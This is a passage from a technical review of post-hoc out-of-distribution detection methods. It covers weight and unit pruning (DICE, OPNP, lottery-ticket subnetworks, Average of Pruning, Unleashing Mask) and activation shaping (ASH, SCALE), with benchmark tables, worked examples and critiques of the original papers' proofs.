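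These results are much less favourable to DICE than those of Sun and Li. DICE improves on energy only on the far-OOD sets of ImageNet-1K, by 1.5 points. On ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets, it loses almost three points, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that ReAct gains more than one. An OOD input that closely resembles a training class probably activates many of the same units as that class, so its contributions pass through the weights that DICE keeps.

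Guglielmo and Masana also found no overall benefit from DICE on the OpenOOD test sets for ImageNet, even after tuning the sparsity. With a ResNet-50, DICE had an average AUROC of 83.80%, compared with 84.03% for energy alone, and its FPR95 was 3.6 points higher. It did far worse with some other architectures.

Later methods choose important units separately for each class. *LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) combines this selection with clipping, much as Sun and Li combined DICE with ReAct. It measures importance with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) selects each class's units using only the final-layer weights and needs no training data. This simplification is reasonable if the units have similar average activations,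 because ranking them by weight then gives nearly the same order as ranking them by contribution.

### Removing the most influential weights as well

Chen and colleagues rank weights by sensitivity, which is the average size of the energy score's gradient with respect to each weight. For the final layer, the gradient of the energy score has a simple form:

∂(energy) / ∂wₖᵢ = pₖ · hᵢ

A weight therefore has high sensitivity if its unit tends to be active when the network gives the weight's class a high probability. Unlike DICE's average, this measure distinguishes a unit's activity on one class from its activity on the others. In the four-unit example, the four weights that DICE keeps have a sensitivity of 0.98 and the other four have a sensitivity of 0.02, so removing the least sensitive half gives the same result as DICE.

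OPNP removes the least sensitive weights and a few of the most sensitive ones, and it can prune whole units in the same way. It computes a unit's sensitivity by averaging the sensitivities of its weights over the classes. Because the probabilities pₖ sum to one, a unit's sensitivity after ReLU is proportional to its average activation on the training data. Removing the most sensitive units therefore removes those that are most active on average.

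On the four ImageNet test sets of Sun and Li, again with a ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues report the following averages.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | 34.75 | 90.77 |
| OPNP, weights only | 34.00 | 92.83 |
| OPNP, units only | 29.12 | 93.61 |
| OPNP, weights and units | 25.93 | 94.20 |
| DICE with ReAct | 27.25 | 93.40 |
| OPNP with ReAct | 23.12 | 94.98 |

Removing only the most sensitive 0.5% of the weights improved detection considerably. This conflicts with the idea that the weights the network relies on most should always be kept. They do matter for classification, since removing the most sensitive 1% lowered ID accuracy from 76.13% to 71.60%, while removing the least sensitive 40% lowered it only to 75.06%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most sensitive weights make the network generalise less well, but acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee. Another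 possibility is that removing these weights works somewhat like clipping, because it prevents a few connections from dominating the score.

Some of OPNP's advantage may come from tuning. Chen and colleagues chose up to four pruning percentages using 50,000 real OOD images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, whereas Sun and Li chose a single sparsity level for DICE using noise.

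DICE and OPNP apply the same mask to every input. *ITP* (2024) starts with a fixed mask that removes redundant weights. For each test input, it then removes further weights whose contributions look overconfident compared with the training data.

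## Subnetworks pruned from the whole model

DICE prunes only the final layer, whereas pruning earlier layers also changes the penultimate activations. In *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that networks are overconfident because they have many more weights than their task requires. They propose that a well-chosen subnetwork separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the whole network does.

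### The lottery ticket hypothesis

According to Frankle and Carbin's 2019 lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network with random initial weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a "winning ticket", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same initial values. The usual way to find one is to train the full network, remove the weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and train again, often over several rounds. In the open-world version of the hypothesis, the subnetwork should also detect OOD inputs better than the full network does.

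### Finding an open-world ticket

Zhou and colleagues fine-tune BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, to classify intents, such as a bank customer's wish to report a lost card.

They then multiply each weight by a gate mᵢ and learn how likely each gate is to stay open, by minimising

expected classification loss + λ · Σᵢ P(mᵢ ≠ 0)

The first term favours weights that help with the task. The second is a sparsity penalty of λ for every weight that is likely to remain.

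Gradient descent cannot train a gate that jumps between 0 and 1, so the method uses a smoother random gate. It draws a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes

sᵢ = sigmoid((log(uᵢ/(1 − uᵢ)) + αᵢ)/β)

Here αᵢ is the learned setting for the weight, and β controls how strongly the values cluster near 0 and 1. The method then stretches sᵢ to a slightly wider range and clips it back to between 0 and 1. If the wider range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, an sᵢ of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is clipped to 0, which closes the gate, while an sᵢ of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is clipped to 1, which opens it fully. Many gates are therefore exactly 0, but αᵢ still receives a gradient.

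After this training, Zhou and colleagues keep the weights whose keep-probability reaches a threshold, reset them to their values in pre-trained BERT, and retrain the subnetwork. They call this one-shot magnitude pruning, although the method selects weights by learned keep-probability rather than size. The initial values come from pre-training, whereas those in the original hypothesis are random. In practice, masking only certain layers was enough, and the choice of layers was another setting to tune.

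### Why the score uses a temperature

The OOD score is the MSP computed after dividing the logits by a temperature T greater than 1, as in ODIN. Zhou and colleagues justify this by observing that an ID request often resembles one or two other intents, so its logits other than the largest are uneven, while those of an OOD request tend to be more alike.

Suppose there are three classes, and an ID and an OOD input both have an MSP of 71.4%. For the ID input, the exponentials of the other two logits are 0.39 and 0.01 times that of the top logit. For the OOD input, both ratios are 0.2. Setting T = 2 replaces each ratio with its square root. The MSP falls to 58.0% for the ID input and 52.8% for the OOD input, so the score now separates them.

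Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It holds if "more uneven" means that moving amounts from larger ratios to smaller ones would turn the ID ratios into the OOD ratios. Their definition, based on distance from equal values, is too loose when there are more than three classes.

They also found that raising T further soon stopped helping. This is expected from the formula, because for large T the score ranks inputs by the top logit minus the average logit, so T no longer affects the order.

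### Results with BERT and RoBERTa

Clinc-Full contains requests for 150 intents and a separate set of OOD requests. The table gives the percentage of OOD inputs that each detector catches while accepting 95% of ID inputs (100 minus FPR95). The figures after ± are standard deviations over at least three runs.

| Network and score | OOD inputs caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full, MSP | 82.27 ± 0.78 | 95.68 ± 0.21 |
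| Full, ODIN | 85.60 ± 0.45 | 96.11 ± 0.22 |
| Full, energy | 85.73 ± 0.74 | 96.08 ± 0.26 |
| Full, Mahalanobis | 84.90 ± 1.14 | 96.79 ± 0.14 |
| Subnetwork, MSP with temperature | 86.90 ± 0.50 | 96.82 ± 0.14 |

The subnetwork outperforms plain MSP by 4.6 points, but ODIN improves on MSP by 3.3 points without any pruning. The subnetwork's lead over energy is 1.2 points, and it shrinks to 0.5 on Clinc-Small, which has fewer training examples per intent.

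The gains are larger on Banking, a collection of customer questions in 77 categories. A random quarter of the categories served as OOD. Here Zhou and colleagues applied the same scores to both networks, which isolates the effect of the subnetwork. StackOverflow, a collection of programming questions, was split the same way. The figures are AUROCs.

| Score | Banking, full | Banking, subnetwork | StackOverflow, full | StackOverflow, subnetwork |
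|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 86.40 ± 1.41 | 89.54 ± 1.67 | 90.08 ± 0.94 | 91.32 ± 0.39 |
| Energy | 86.07 ± 1.73 | 89.27 ± 1.88 | 90.11 ± 0.97 | 91.38 ± 0.34 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.31 ± 2.20 | 90.34 ± 1.31 | 90.71 ± 0.78 | 91.21 ± 0.35 |

With three runs each, the difference of 3.2 points for energy on Banking would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, and the other scores add little independent support because they use the same networks.

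RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more pre-training, gave weaker results. This table again shows the percentage of OOD inputs caught. Entropy measures how evenly the softmax spreads probability over the classes.

| Score | Banking, full | Banking, subnetwork | StackOverflow, full | StackOverflow, subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 41.27 ± 4.14 | 42.41 ± 3.72 | 32.85 ± 2.01 | 33.06 ± 4.72 |
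| Entropy | 38.90 ± 5.13 | 38.73 ± 1.08 | 30.44 ± 2.12 | 31.54 ± 2.93 |
| Mahalanobis | 5.88 ± 2.85 | 40.70 ± 2.48 | 31.58 ± 2.91 | 32.62 ± 4.22 |

Most of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations. The one large gain, for the Mahalanobis score on Banking, came from a baseline that failed. The full system's overall accuracy was 7.83% with that score and about 76% with the others.

Training time may also explain part of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues trained the full BERT for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, but chose among 15, 20 and 30 epochs for the subnetwork. Stopping earlier can improve OOD detection on its own, as later experiments on images show. But on Clinc-Full, the masked network detected OOD inputs well even without retraining.

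### Does a full network have to be more confident?

Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof that the full network is more overconfident than its winning ticket. Let S⁺ be the weights in the subnetwork and S⁻ the rest. Bayes' theorem gives

p(Y | X, S⁺, S⁻) = p(Y | X, S⁺) · p(S⁻ | X, Y, S⁺) / p(S⁻ | X, S⁺)

The left side is the full network's probability for Y, and the first factor on the right is the subnetwork's. The full network is therefore at least as confident in Y as the subnetwork if the fraction is at least 1.

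To show this, they treat Y as one of many tasks that the network could perform, and write the denominator as a sum over tasks. They assume that every task other than Y has a probability near zero, which leaves

p(S⁻ | X, S⁺) = p(S⁻ | X, Y, S⁺) · p(Y | X, S⁺)

The fraction then equals 1/p(Y | X, S⁺), which is at least 1 because no probability exceeds 1.

The proof is flawed because the probabilities of all the tasks must sum to one. If every other task has a probability near zero, then p(Y | X, S⁺) is near one, and so is the fraction. The claimed inequality then becomes an equality, so the proof shows no difference between the networks. Putting the fraction back into the first equation also gives the full network a probability of exactly one, whatever the input.

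The symbol Y first means a class and later a task in the argument. If it means a class throughout, the conclusion can't hold as a strict inequality for every class. Suppose the subnetwork gives two classes 70% and 30%. The full network cannot give one class more without giving the other less, because its probabilities must also sum to 100%.

The case for overconfidence thus depends on measurements. On StackOverflow, Zhou and colleagues found that the subnetwork was better calibrated, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) also reports lower calibration error after masking classifier weights during training, with a slight loss of accuracy. But better calibration need not improve OOD detection. Replacing every confidence p with p² can change calibration a great deal, but it keeps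 the inputs in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same.

### Average of Pruning

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, turned to pruning after tracking how OOD detection changed during training. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose, then fell as the training error approached zero, even though accuracy on ID test images was still improving. Late in training, AUROC also varied sharply between neighbouring checkpoints of the same run, while test accuracy stayed stable. Small random changes to the final weights had a similar effect.

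AoP uses pruning to address the fall and weight averaging to address the instability. It prunes with the lottery ticket procedure, which trains the network, removes the smallest 20% of the remaining weights across all layers, resets the others to their values from an early training step, and repeats. Nine rounds leave 0.8⁹, or about 13%, of the weights. Weight averaging replaces the final weights with the mean of the weights at successive checkpoints.

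The following results use MSP on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets.

| Network | AUROC, ResNet-18 | FPR95, ResNet-18 | AUROC, WideResNet-28-10 | FPR95, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 91.63 | 50.00 | 91.24 | 46.21 |
| Pruned | 92.94 | 46.19 | 93.43 | 41.55 |
| Pruned and averaged | 93.32 | 45.95 | 93.99 | 37.22 |

Most of the gain in AUROC came from pruning, and adding averaging substantially improved FPR95 only for the WideResNet. The combination helped max-logit more, lowering its FPR95 from 35.09% to 25.80% on the ResNet-18. Classification accuracy barely changed.

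Random pruning made detection worse, and continuing from the trained weights worked less well than resetting them. Three methods that prune during training instead of in separate rounds reached AUROCs of 92.4% to 92.8% at 80% sparsity, so part of the benefit does not depend on lottery tickets. Removing the smallest weights seems to work better here than in DICE's tests, where it helped only a little when applied to the final layer.

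The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where Cheng and colleagues removed 80% of a ResNet-50's weights in one step. AUROC averaged over Places, SUN and Textures rose from 70.7% to 71.3% for energy and from 75.4% to 77.5% for max-logit. The full network's 70.7% for energy was a low baseline, since Sun and colleagues measured 84.9% on the same three datasets.

### A model of too many features

Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall in AUROC to features that ID and OOD images share. In their mathematical model, one special feature has an average of +1 or −1 on ID inputs, depending on the class, but 0 on OOD inputs. A further d common features have small averages of ±η on both. All features have random noise with standard deviation σ. The best ID classifier is

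f(x) = x₁ + η · (x₂ + … + x_{d+1})

and |f(x)| serves as the OOD score. Common features make classification more accurate because each one carries a little information about the class. They also add the same average amount to ID and OOD scores, along with more noise, so the special feature stands out less.

Cheng and colleagues show that the share of accepted OOD inputs rises steeply with d when the threshold is fixed. This overstates the harm, because ID scores rise too, and a real detector would raise its threshold to match. AUROC avoids this problem. With their values of σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the model implies the following:

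| Common features | ID classification error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 63.5% |
| 10,000 | 7.9% | 66.6% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 61.3% |
| 500,000 | below 0.1% | 53.9% |

AUROC first rises and then falls while classification keeps improving. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they widened a WideResNet-28.

The model gives less support to pruning itself, because its best solution has smaller weights but no zeros. The remedy applied is LASSO, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which subtracts a constant λ from every weight and stops at zero. Because the common features all have the same weight η, LASSO either shrinks all their weights or sets them all to zero. With 50,000 common features, setting the weights to zero raises AUROC from 61.3% to 63.5% but also raises the ID error to 15.9%. Shrinking them from 0.01 to 0.002 gives an AUROC of about 73% with an ID error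 of 3.4%.

### What Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning removes

OPNP, a method by Chen and colleagues, ranks weights by the average size of the energy score's gradient. It is also based on the premise that excess weights cause overconfidence, but it removes only final-layer weights and penultimate-layer units, and it does no retraining.

OPNP prunes both the least and the most sensitive weights and units, but in different proportions. When searching for the best settings, Chen and colleagues allowed the removal of up to 60% of the least sensitive weights but at most 5% of the most sensitive ones. For units, the limit was 50% at each end. Removing the most sensitive units helped more than removing the least sensitive ones, and in one experiment they removed the top 30%. OPNP can therefore discard many of the units that are most active on ID data, whereas lottery-ticket methods try to keep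 the parts that matter most for the task.

Chen and colleagues argue that removing weights with low ID sensitivity lowers OOD logits more than ID logits, because those weights matter more on OOD data. In their score plots, however, scores rose for both ID and OOD inputs after pruning, and the OOD scores became more tightly clustered. Removing negative weights would be expected to raise scores, so the better separation must come from how the two distributions changed relative to each other. Pruning also reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on ID images by 1.5 percentage points.

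### Unleashing Mask

Zhu, Li and colleagues (*Unleashing Mask*, 2023) observed the same mid-training peak in OOD detection as Cheng and colleagues, and tried to recover that performance from a fully trained network. On CIFAR-10, the energy score detected OOD inputs best at around epoch 60 of 100. Ordinary early stopping would miss this stage, because the loss on ID test images was still falling. Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute the later decline to atypical training images, such as pictures with unclear outlines or cluttered backgrounds. The network learns these images last, and learning them makes it more confident on OOD inputs.

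The method first needs an estimate of how high the training loss was at the better stage. It removes a small random share of the weights in every layer, keeping between 97% and 99.5%, which makes the network misclassify some atypical images again. The average loss b of this damaged network becomes the target. The method then restores the original weights and fine-tunes them to minimise

|L − b| + b

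where L is the current training loss. If b is 0.10 and L is 0.01, the objective pushes the loss up, and if L rises above 0.10, it pushes the loss down again. The method never has to identify the atypical images individually.

Fine-tuning the weights this way can damage classification. A second version, UMAP, leaves the weights alone and learns a pruning mask with the same objective. The masked network computes the OOD score, while the original network still classifies the accepted inputs. The averages over the OOD sets, using the energy score, were:

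| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 92.07 | 42.69 | 94.01 | 76.29 | 78.46 | 74.86 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 93.73 | 33.29 | 92.80 | 76.22 | 74.05 | 64.55 |
| Learned mask (UMAP) | 93.97 | 30.71 | 94.01 | 75.57 | 72.21 | 74.86 |

Fine-tuning cost ten points of accuracy on CIFAR-100. The mask avoids this loss, but there it improves only FPR95 and slightly lowers AUROC.

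Zhu and colleagues also compared UMAP with a mask trained on the ordinary classification loss. UMAP had the lower FPR95, so its benefit does not come from sparsity alone. Fine-tuning the weights towards UMAP's loss target, without pruning, also improved FPR95 on both datasets, which suggests that the target matters more than the pruning.

Results on the OpenOOD test sets are more mixed. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) lists the benchmark's AUROCs for UMAP and the plain energy score.

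| ID data | Near-OOD, energy | Near-OOD, UMAP | Far-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.58 | 91.00 | 91.21 | 94.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.91 | 79.49 | 79.77 | 81.62 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.50 | 81.08 | 90.86 | 91.62 |

UMAP improves far-OOD detection in all three cases but worsens near-OOD detection on the two datasets with more classes. Forgetting atypical images may be risky when there are many similar classes, because the network could forget details that distinguish a training class from a similar one.

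### Is overparameterization the cause?

If excess weights caused overconfidence, smaller networks should detect OOD inputs better. Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* by training networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the training images given wrong labels, which makes the effects of memorisation easier to see. Detection improved with width at first, worsened near the point where a network could only just fit its training data, and then improved again. The table compares the AUROC of the best network below that point with that of the widest network, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Swin and ViT are transformers.

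| Network | MSP, narrower | MSP, widest | Energy, narrower | Energy, widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 74.33 | 72.68 | 70.78 | 70.24 |
| ResNet-18 | 71.21 | 75.37 | 67.58 | 73.61 |
| Swin | 61.89 | 65.44 | 55.52 | 66.92 |
| ViT | 65.18 | 62.96 | 63.08 | 66.79 |

More weights helped the ResNet and Swin by several points, slightly hurt the small convolutional network, and had opposite effects on the two scores for ViT. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that overparameterized networks are worse at OOD detection. The ratio of within-class to between-class spread, which Zhang and Xiang call WFC, was a better predictor than accuracy of which architectures benefited from width.

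The theory of Ben Ammar and colleagues suggests why detection is worst in the middle of the size range. For a simple linear classifier with p features and n training examples, their bounds on the detection error contain the factor p/(n − p − 1) when p is well below n, and n/(p − n − 1) when it is well above. With 1,000 examples, the factor is about 1 for 500 features, 110 for 990 features, and 1 again for 2,000. The factor peaks when p is close to n, so removing features can move a model towards the peak or away from it. The comparison with pruning is only approximate, because a pruned network's weights are selected from a larger network.

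Other evidence is also mixed. In *Simplification Is All You Need against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reduced overconfidence by training smaller networks to imitate larger ones and by removing some of the ReLU operations. But *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024) reports that AUROC dropped sharply when about half the weights were removed from a detector that works by reconstructing its inputs.

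Retraining can also change confidence by itself. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), fine-tuning an unpruned vision transformer on labelled images raised its average confidence from 78% to 89%. Pruned versions fine-tuned on labels were also more confident than the original at every sparsity up to 70%. Comparing a pruned and retrained network with the original mixes the effects of pruning and retraining, so a fair test would also retrain the full network.

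Xu and Yang propose nearly the opposite cause of overconfidence. They argue that trained classifiers already depend on too few final-layer weights, so an OOD input that happens to trigger those weights gets a high score. Their method, SPCP, caps each product of weight and activation during training, which forces the classifier to spread its decisions over more weights. This can improve detection as much as pruning does. On CIFAR-10, SPCP raised the energy score's near-OOD AUROC from 87.58% to 91.57%, slightly above UMAP's 91.00%. On CIFAR-100, it raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.3 points, while UMAP lowered it by 1.4.

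## ASH and SCALE: pruning small activations, or only rescaling them

ASH, short for activation shaping, prunes activations separately for each input, whereas the methods in the last two sections prune weights, mostly the same ones for every input. ASH sets most of an input's smaller penultimate activations to zero, then leaves the rest unchanged, makes them equal or enlarges them. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) reported large gains from this in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

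That result is puzzling because ReAct suppresses the largest activations to stop them from inflating the scores of OOD inputs, while the best-known version of ASH keeps and multiplies them. Djurisic and colleagues had no firm explanation and publicly asked for one. The most useful answer so far comes from SCALE, a later method that keeps ASH's multiplication but drops its pruning.

### Three versions of ASH

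For a pruning percentage p, ASH finds the pth percentile of the input's own activations and sets everything below it to zero. Let s₁ be the sum of the activations before pruning and s₂ the sum after it. The three versions differ in how they treat the n activations that remain:

| Version | Remaining activations |
|---|---|
| ASH-P | unchanged |
| ASH-B | all set to s₁/n, which restores the original total |
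| ASH-S | multiplied by exp(s₁/s₂) |

The network then computes its logits and energy score as usual. ASH needs no statistics from the training data, unlike ReAct and DICE.

Setting the threshold separately for each input is important. For ASH-S at 90%, Djurisic and colleagues found an average FPR95 on ImageNet of 54.7% with a single threshold from the training data and 22.8% with separate thresholds. With separate thresholds, every input keeps the same number of units, so s₁/s₂ depends only on how the activations are distributed within the input, not on their overall strength.

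The ImageNet tests used a ResNet-50 and the same four OOD sets as the ReAct experiments. The table gives FPR95 when ASH-P pruned 60% of activations, ASH-B 65% and ASH-S 90%.

| OOD set | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 20.38 | 44.57 | 14.21 | 11.49 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 24.20 | 52.88 | 22.08 | 27.98 |
| Places | 64.92 | 33.85 | 61.79 | 33.45 | 39.78 |
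| Textures | 53.72 | 47.30 | 42.06 | 21.17 | 11.93 |
| Average | 58.41 | 31.43 | 50.32 | 22.73 | 22.80 |

ASH-B and ASH-S both beat ReAct by almost nine points on average, and both beat the combination of DICE and ReAct (27.25%). ASH-S's lead over ReAct came from the plants and especially the textures; it did worse than ReAct on the two collections of scenes. DICE with ReAct still beat every version of ASH on the smaller MobileNet-v2.

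The 90% setting for ASH-S is also the best in a sweep over these same four test sets, so the figure may be slightly optimistic. However, the method is not very sensitive to this setting, as FPR95 stays below 25% for every tested value between 85% and 94%.

Pruning reduces classification accuracy surprisingly little. The ResNet-50's ID accuracy is 76.13% without pruning, and with ASH-S it falls to 76.01% when 65% of the activations are removed, 74.98% at 90% and 64.98% at 99%. ASH-B at 65% lowers accuracy more, to 74.12%, because it overwrites more of the remaining values. As with ReAct, a system can avoid any loss of accuracy by classifying from the original activations.

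Djurisic and colleagues also tried replacing the remaining activations with random numbers between 0 and 10. With 65% of the activations pruned, FPR95 was 45.4%, well below the plain energy score's 58.4%. The random values carry no information about the input, so the detector must be relying on which units are among the most active. For an ID input, these units tend to have large weights for a single class, while an OOD input activates a less coherent set.

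### SCALE: the same factor without pruning

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, separated the two steps of ASH-S. Their method, SCALE, computes

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations above the pth percentile)

and multiplies every activation by exp(r). This is the factor of ASH-S, but nothing is set to zero.

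Suppose p is 50%, so that the top two of four units count. The activations (3, 3, 2, 2) add up to 10 and the top two add up to 6, which gives r = 1.67 and a factor of 5.3. The activations (7, 1, 1, 1) also add up to 10, but the top two add up to 8, which gives r = 1.25 and a factor of 3.5. The factor is therefore larger when activation is spread more evenly across the units. It ranges from e, or about 2.7, when the top units have all the activation, to exp(1/(1 − p)) when all units are equal.

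The next table shows the result of applying each method to both inputs, with a ceiling of 2 for ReAct. When several units tie, ASH keeps one of them.

| Method | Even input | Total | Uneven input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3, 2, 2) | 10 | (7, 1, 1, 1) | 10 |
| ReAct | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 5 |
| ASH-P | (3, 3, 0, 0) | 6 | (7, 1, 0, 0) | 8 |
| ASH-B | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 10 | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 10 |
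| ASH-S | (15.9, 15.9, 0, 0) | 31.8 | (24.4, 3.5, 0, 0) | 27.9 |
| SCALE | (15.9, 15.9, 10.6, 10.6) | 52.9 | (24.4, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5) | 34.9 |

ReAct shrinks the spike and SCALE enlarges it, but both cut the uneven input's total relative to the even input's, ReAct to 63% and SCALE to 66%. Detection depends only on how inputs rank, and both methods rank the input with a spike lower, which resolves most of the puzzle. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) make the same connection in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where they explain the lower r of OOD inputs by the spikes that Sun and colleagues observed. ASH-B is even closer to clipping, since it lowers the 7 to 5.

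If clipping and scaling exploit the same difference between inputs, using both should add little. Results from combining them give this account some support. Djurisic and colleagues found that adding ReAct to ASH-S raised FPR95 on ImageNet from 22.8% to 24.9% and made little difference on the two CIFAR datasets, though they used the same ReAct ceiling of 1 for all three.

Clipping and scaling are still not interchangeable. The ratio r is the same for (3, 3, 2, 2) and (30, 30, 20, 20), so SCALE does not correct for an unfamiliar input that activates many units strongly. Unlike clipping, SCALE also sets no upper limit on the score.

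Scaling also changes what the energy score measures. Kim and colleagues calculated how much of the energy score comes from the largest logit. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 the share was 97.6% on ID inputs and 92.3% on OOD inputs before scaling, and at least 99.9% on both after it. If the biases are small, the score is then nearly exp(r) times the original top logit. For a positive logit, taking the logarithm leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

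r + log(max-logit)

SCALE combines a measure of evenness with a measure of how well the input fits its best class. The exponential helps because it gives evenness more influence on the ranking than a linear factor would. With the linear factor s₁/s₂, the average FPR95 of ASH-S was 36.7% instead of 22.8%.

### The theorem

Xu and colleagues model ID activations as the theory of ReAct does, with a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation σ, followed by ReLU. They model OOD activations the same way, but with separate values of μ and σ. Their theorem states that if μ/σ is higher for ID inputs, there is a range of percentiles for which the top activations make up a smaller share of the total on ID inputs than on OOD inputs. The scaling factor r is one divided by that share, so it is larger for ID inputs.

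The range depends on

C(p) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

where z is the pth percentile of the standard normal distribution, and φ and Φ are its height and the area to the left, as in the theory of ReAct. C(p) is the average of the draws above that percentile, and the theorem requires it to be large enough.

The proof uses two rough approximations. It drops a term of the average activation by treating σ as very small, and it replaces 1/(1 + Cσ/μ) with 1 − Cσ/μ. The second approximation is accurate only when C is small compared with μ/σ, but the theorem is about large values of C, and C is already 1.55 at the 85th percentile.

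The conclusion survives without either step. Writing g for μ/σ, the exact share of the top activations is

(1 − p)(g + C) / (g · Φ(g) + φ(g))

as long as the percentile threshold is above zero. This share falls as g rises whenever C exceeds φ(g)/Φ(g), and that inequality turns out to be the same condition as a positive threshold. So within the model, ID inputs get the larger factor at every percentile that exceeds their fraction of zero activations.

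The numbers used earlier for ReAct fit this model too. There, μ was 0.5 for both groups, and σ was 0.5 for ID activations and 1 for unskewed OOD ones, so the ratios μ/σ are 1 and 0.5. At the 85th percentile the results are:

| | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Share held by the top 15% | 35% | 44% |
| r | 2.83 | 2.26 |
| Factor exp(r) | 16.9 | 9.6 |
| Average activation before scaling | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Average activation after scaling | 9.2 | 6.7 |

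Clipping at 1 made the ID and OOD averages equal, and scaling makes the ID average higher. A wider spread of OOD activations is enough for both methods to work.

The assumptions are less certain than the mathematics. Xu and colleagues support the assumption of a normal distribution with a chi-square test. Its average p-values, between 0.08 and 0.30 across the datasets, do not reject normality, which is weaker than confirming it, and Sun and colleagues found OOD activations to be skewed. Guglielmo and Masana report that SCALE's condition on the ordering of the inputs fails in three of the four main OpenOOD set-ups, and that scaling also fails when activations can be negative.

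### Does pruning hurt?

Xu and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that pruning makes detection worse. If small activations make up a larger share of the total on ID inputs, they reason, pruning them lowers ID scores more than OOD scores. In their ImageNet experiment, AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more activations without rescaling the rest.

Djurisic and colleagues found the opposite. Compared with the plain energy score, ASH-P, which only prunes, raised AUROC from 86.17% to 89.04% on ImageNet, from 94.57% to 95.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.19% to 82.71% on CIFAR-100.

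The theorem doesn't show whether pruning helps, because it concerns the total activation, while the score depends on the logits. If an ID input's small activations mostly belong to units with little weight for its class, removing them lowers the total but hardly changes the top logit. Sun and Li observed that many such weak contributions add to the logits of OOD inputs, in which case pruning would help. Whether it helps in practice depends on the final layer's weights, which the theorem's model doesn't include.

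Comparing SCALE with ASH-S is a cleaner test of pruning because both multiply by the same factor. Xu and colleagues ran both at the 85th percentile with a ResNet-50 on the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets for ImageNet.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 76.18 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 | 75.58 |
| ASH-S | 79.63 | 96.47 | 75.51 |
| SCALE | 81.36 | 96.53 | 76.18 |

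When activations are already rescaled, pruning the small ones lowers detection performance by 1.7 points on near-OOD inputs and hardly at all on far-OOD ones. On textures, pruning improves it slightly, from 97.63% to 97.87%. Small activations probably carry some of the finer detail that distinguishes a training class from a similar unfamiliar one.

The four-unit example from earlier sections shows how pruning can undo the benefit of scaling. Each input has at most two active units, so if the denominator of r sums the top two units, r is 1 for every input and SCALE leaves their ranking unchanged. If the denominator includes only the top unit, r is 2 for the ID inputs (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2) and 1.2 for the OOD input (1, 0, 5, 0). SCALE then raises the ID inputs' top logit from 4 to 29.6 and the OOD input's from 5.5 to 18.3, so the ID inputs correctly rank above the OOD input. ASH-S applies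 the same scaling but also discards one of the two units that identify each ID input. The top logit is then 14.8 for the ID inputs and 16.6 for the OOD input, so the OOD input still ranks first, as it did before scaling.

### SCALE's results and its percentile

On the four OOD sets from the ReAct experiments, SCALE had an average FPR95 of 20.05%, compared with 22.80% for ASH-S. Most of the improvement came from SUN and Places, the two sets on which ASH-S had done worse than ReAct. The CIFAR results below are averages over six OOD sets and use the same DenseNet that Sun and Li used for DICE.

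| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 26.55 | 94.57 | 68.45 | 81.19 |
| DICE | 20.83 | 95.24 | 49.72 | 87.23 |
| ASH-P | 23.45 | 95.22 | 64.53 | 82.71 |
| ASH-B | 20.23 | 96.02 | 48.73 | 88.04 |
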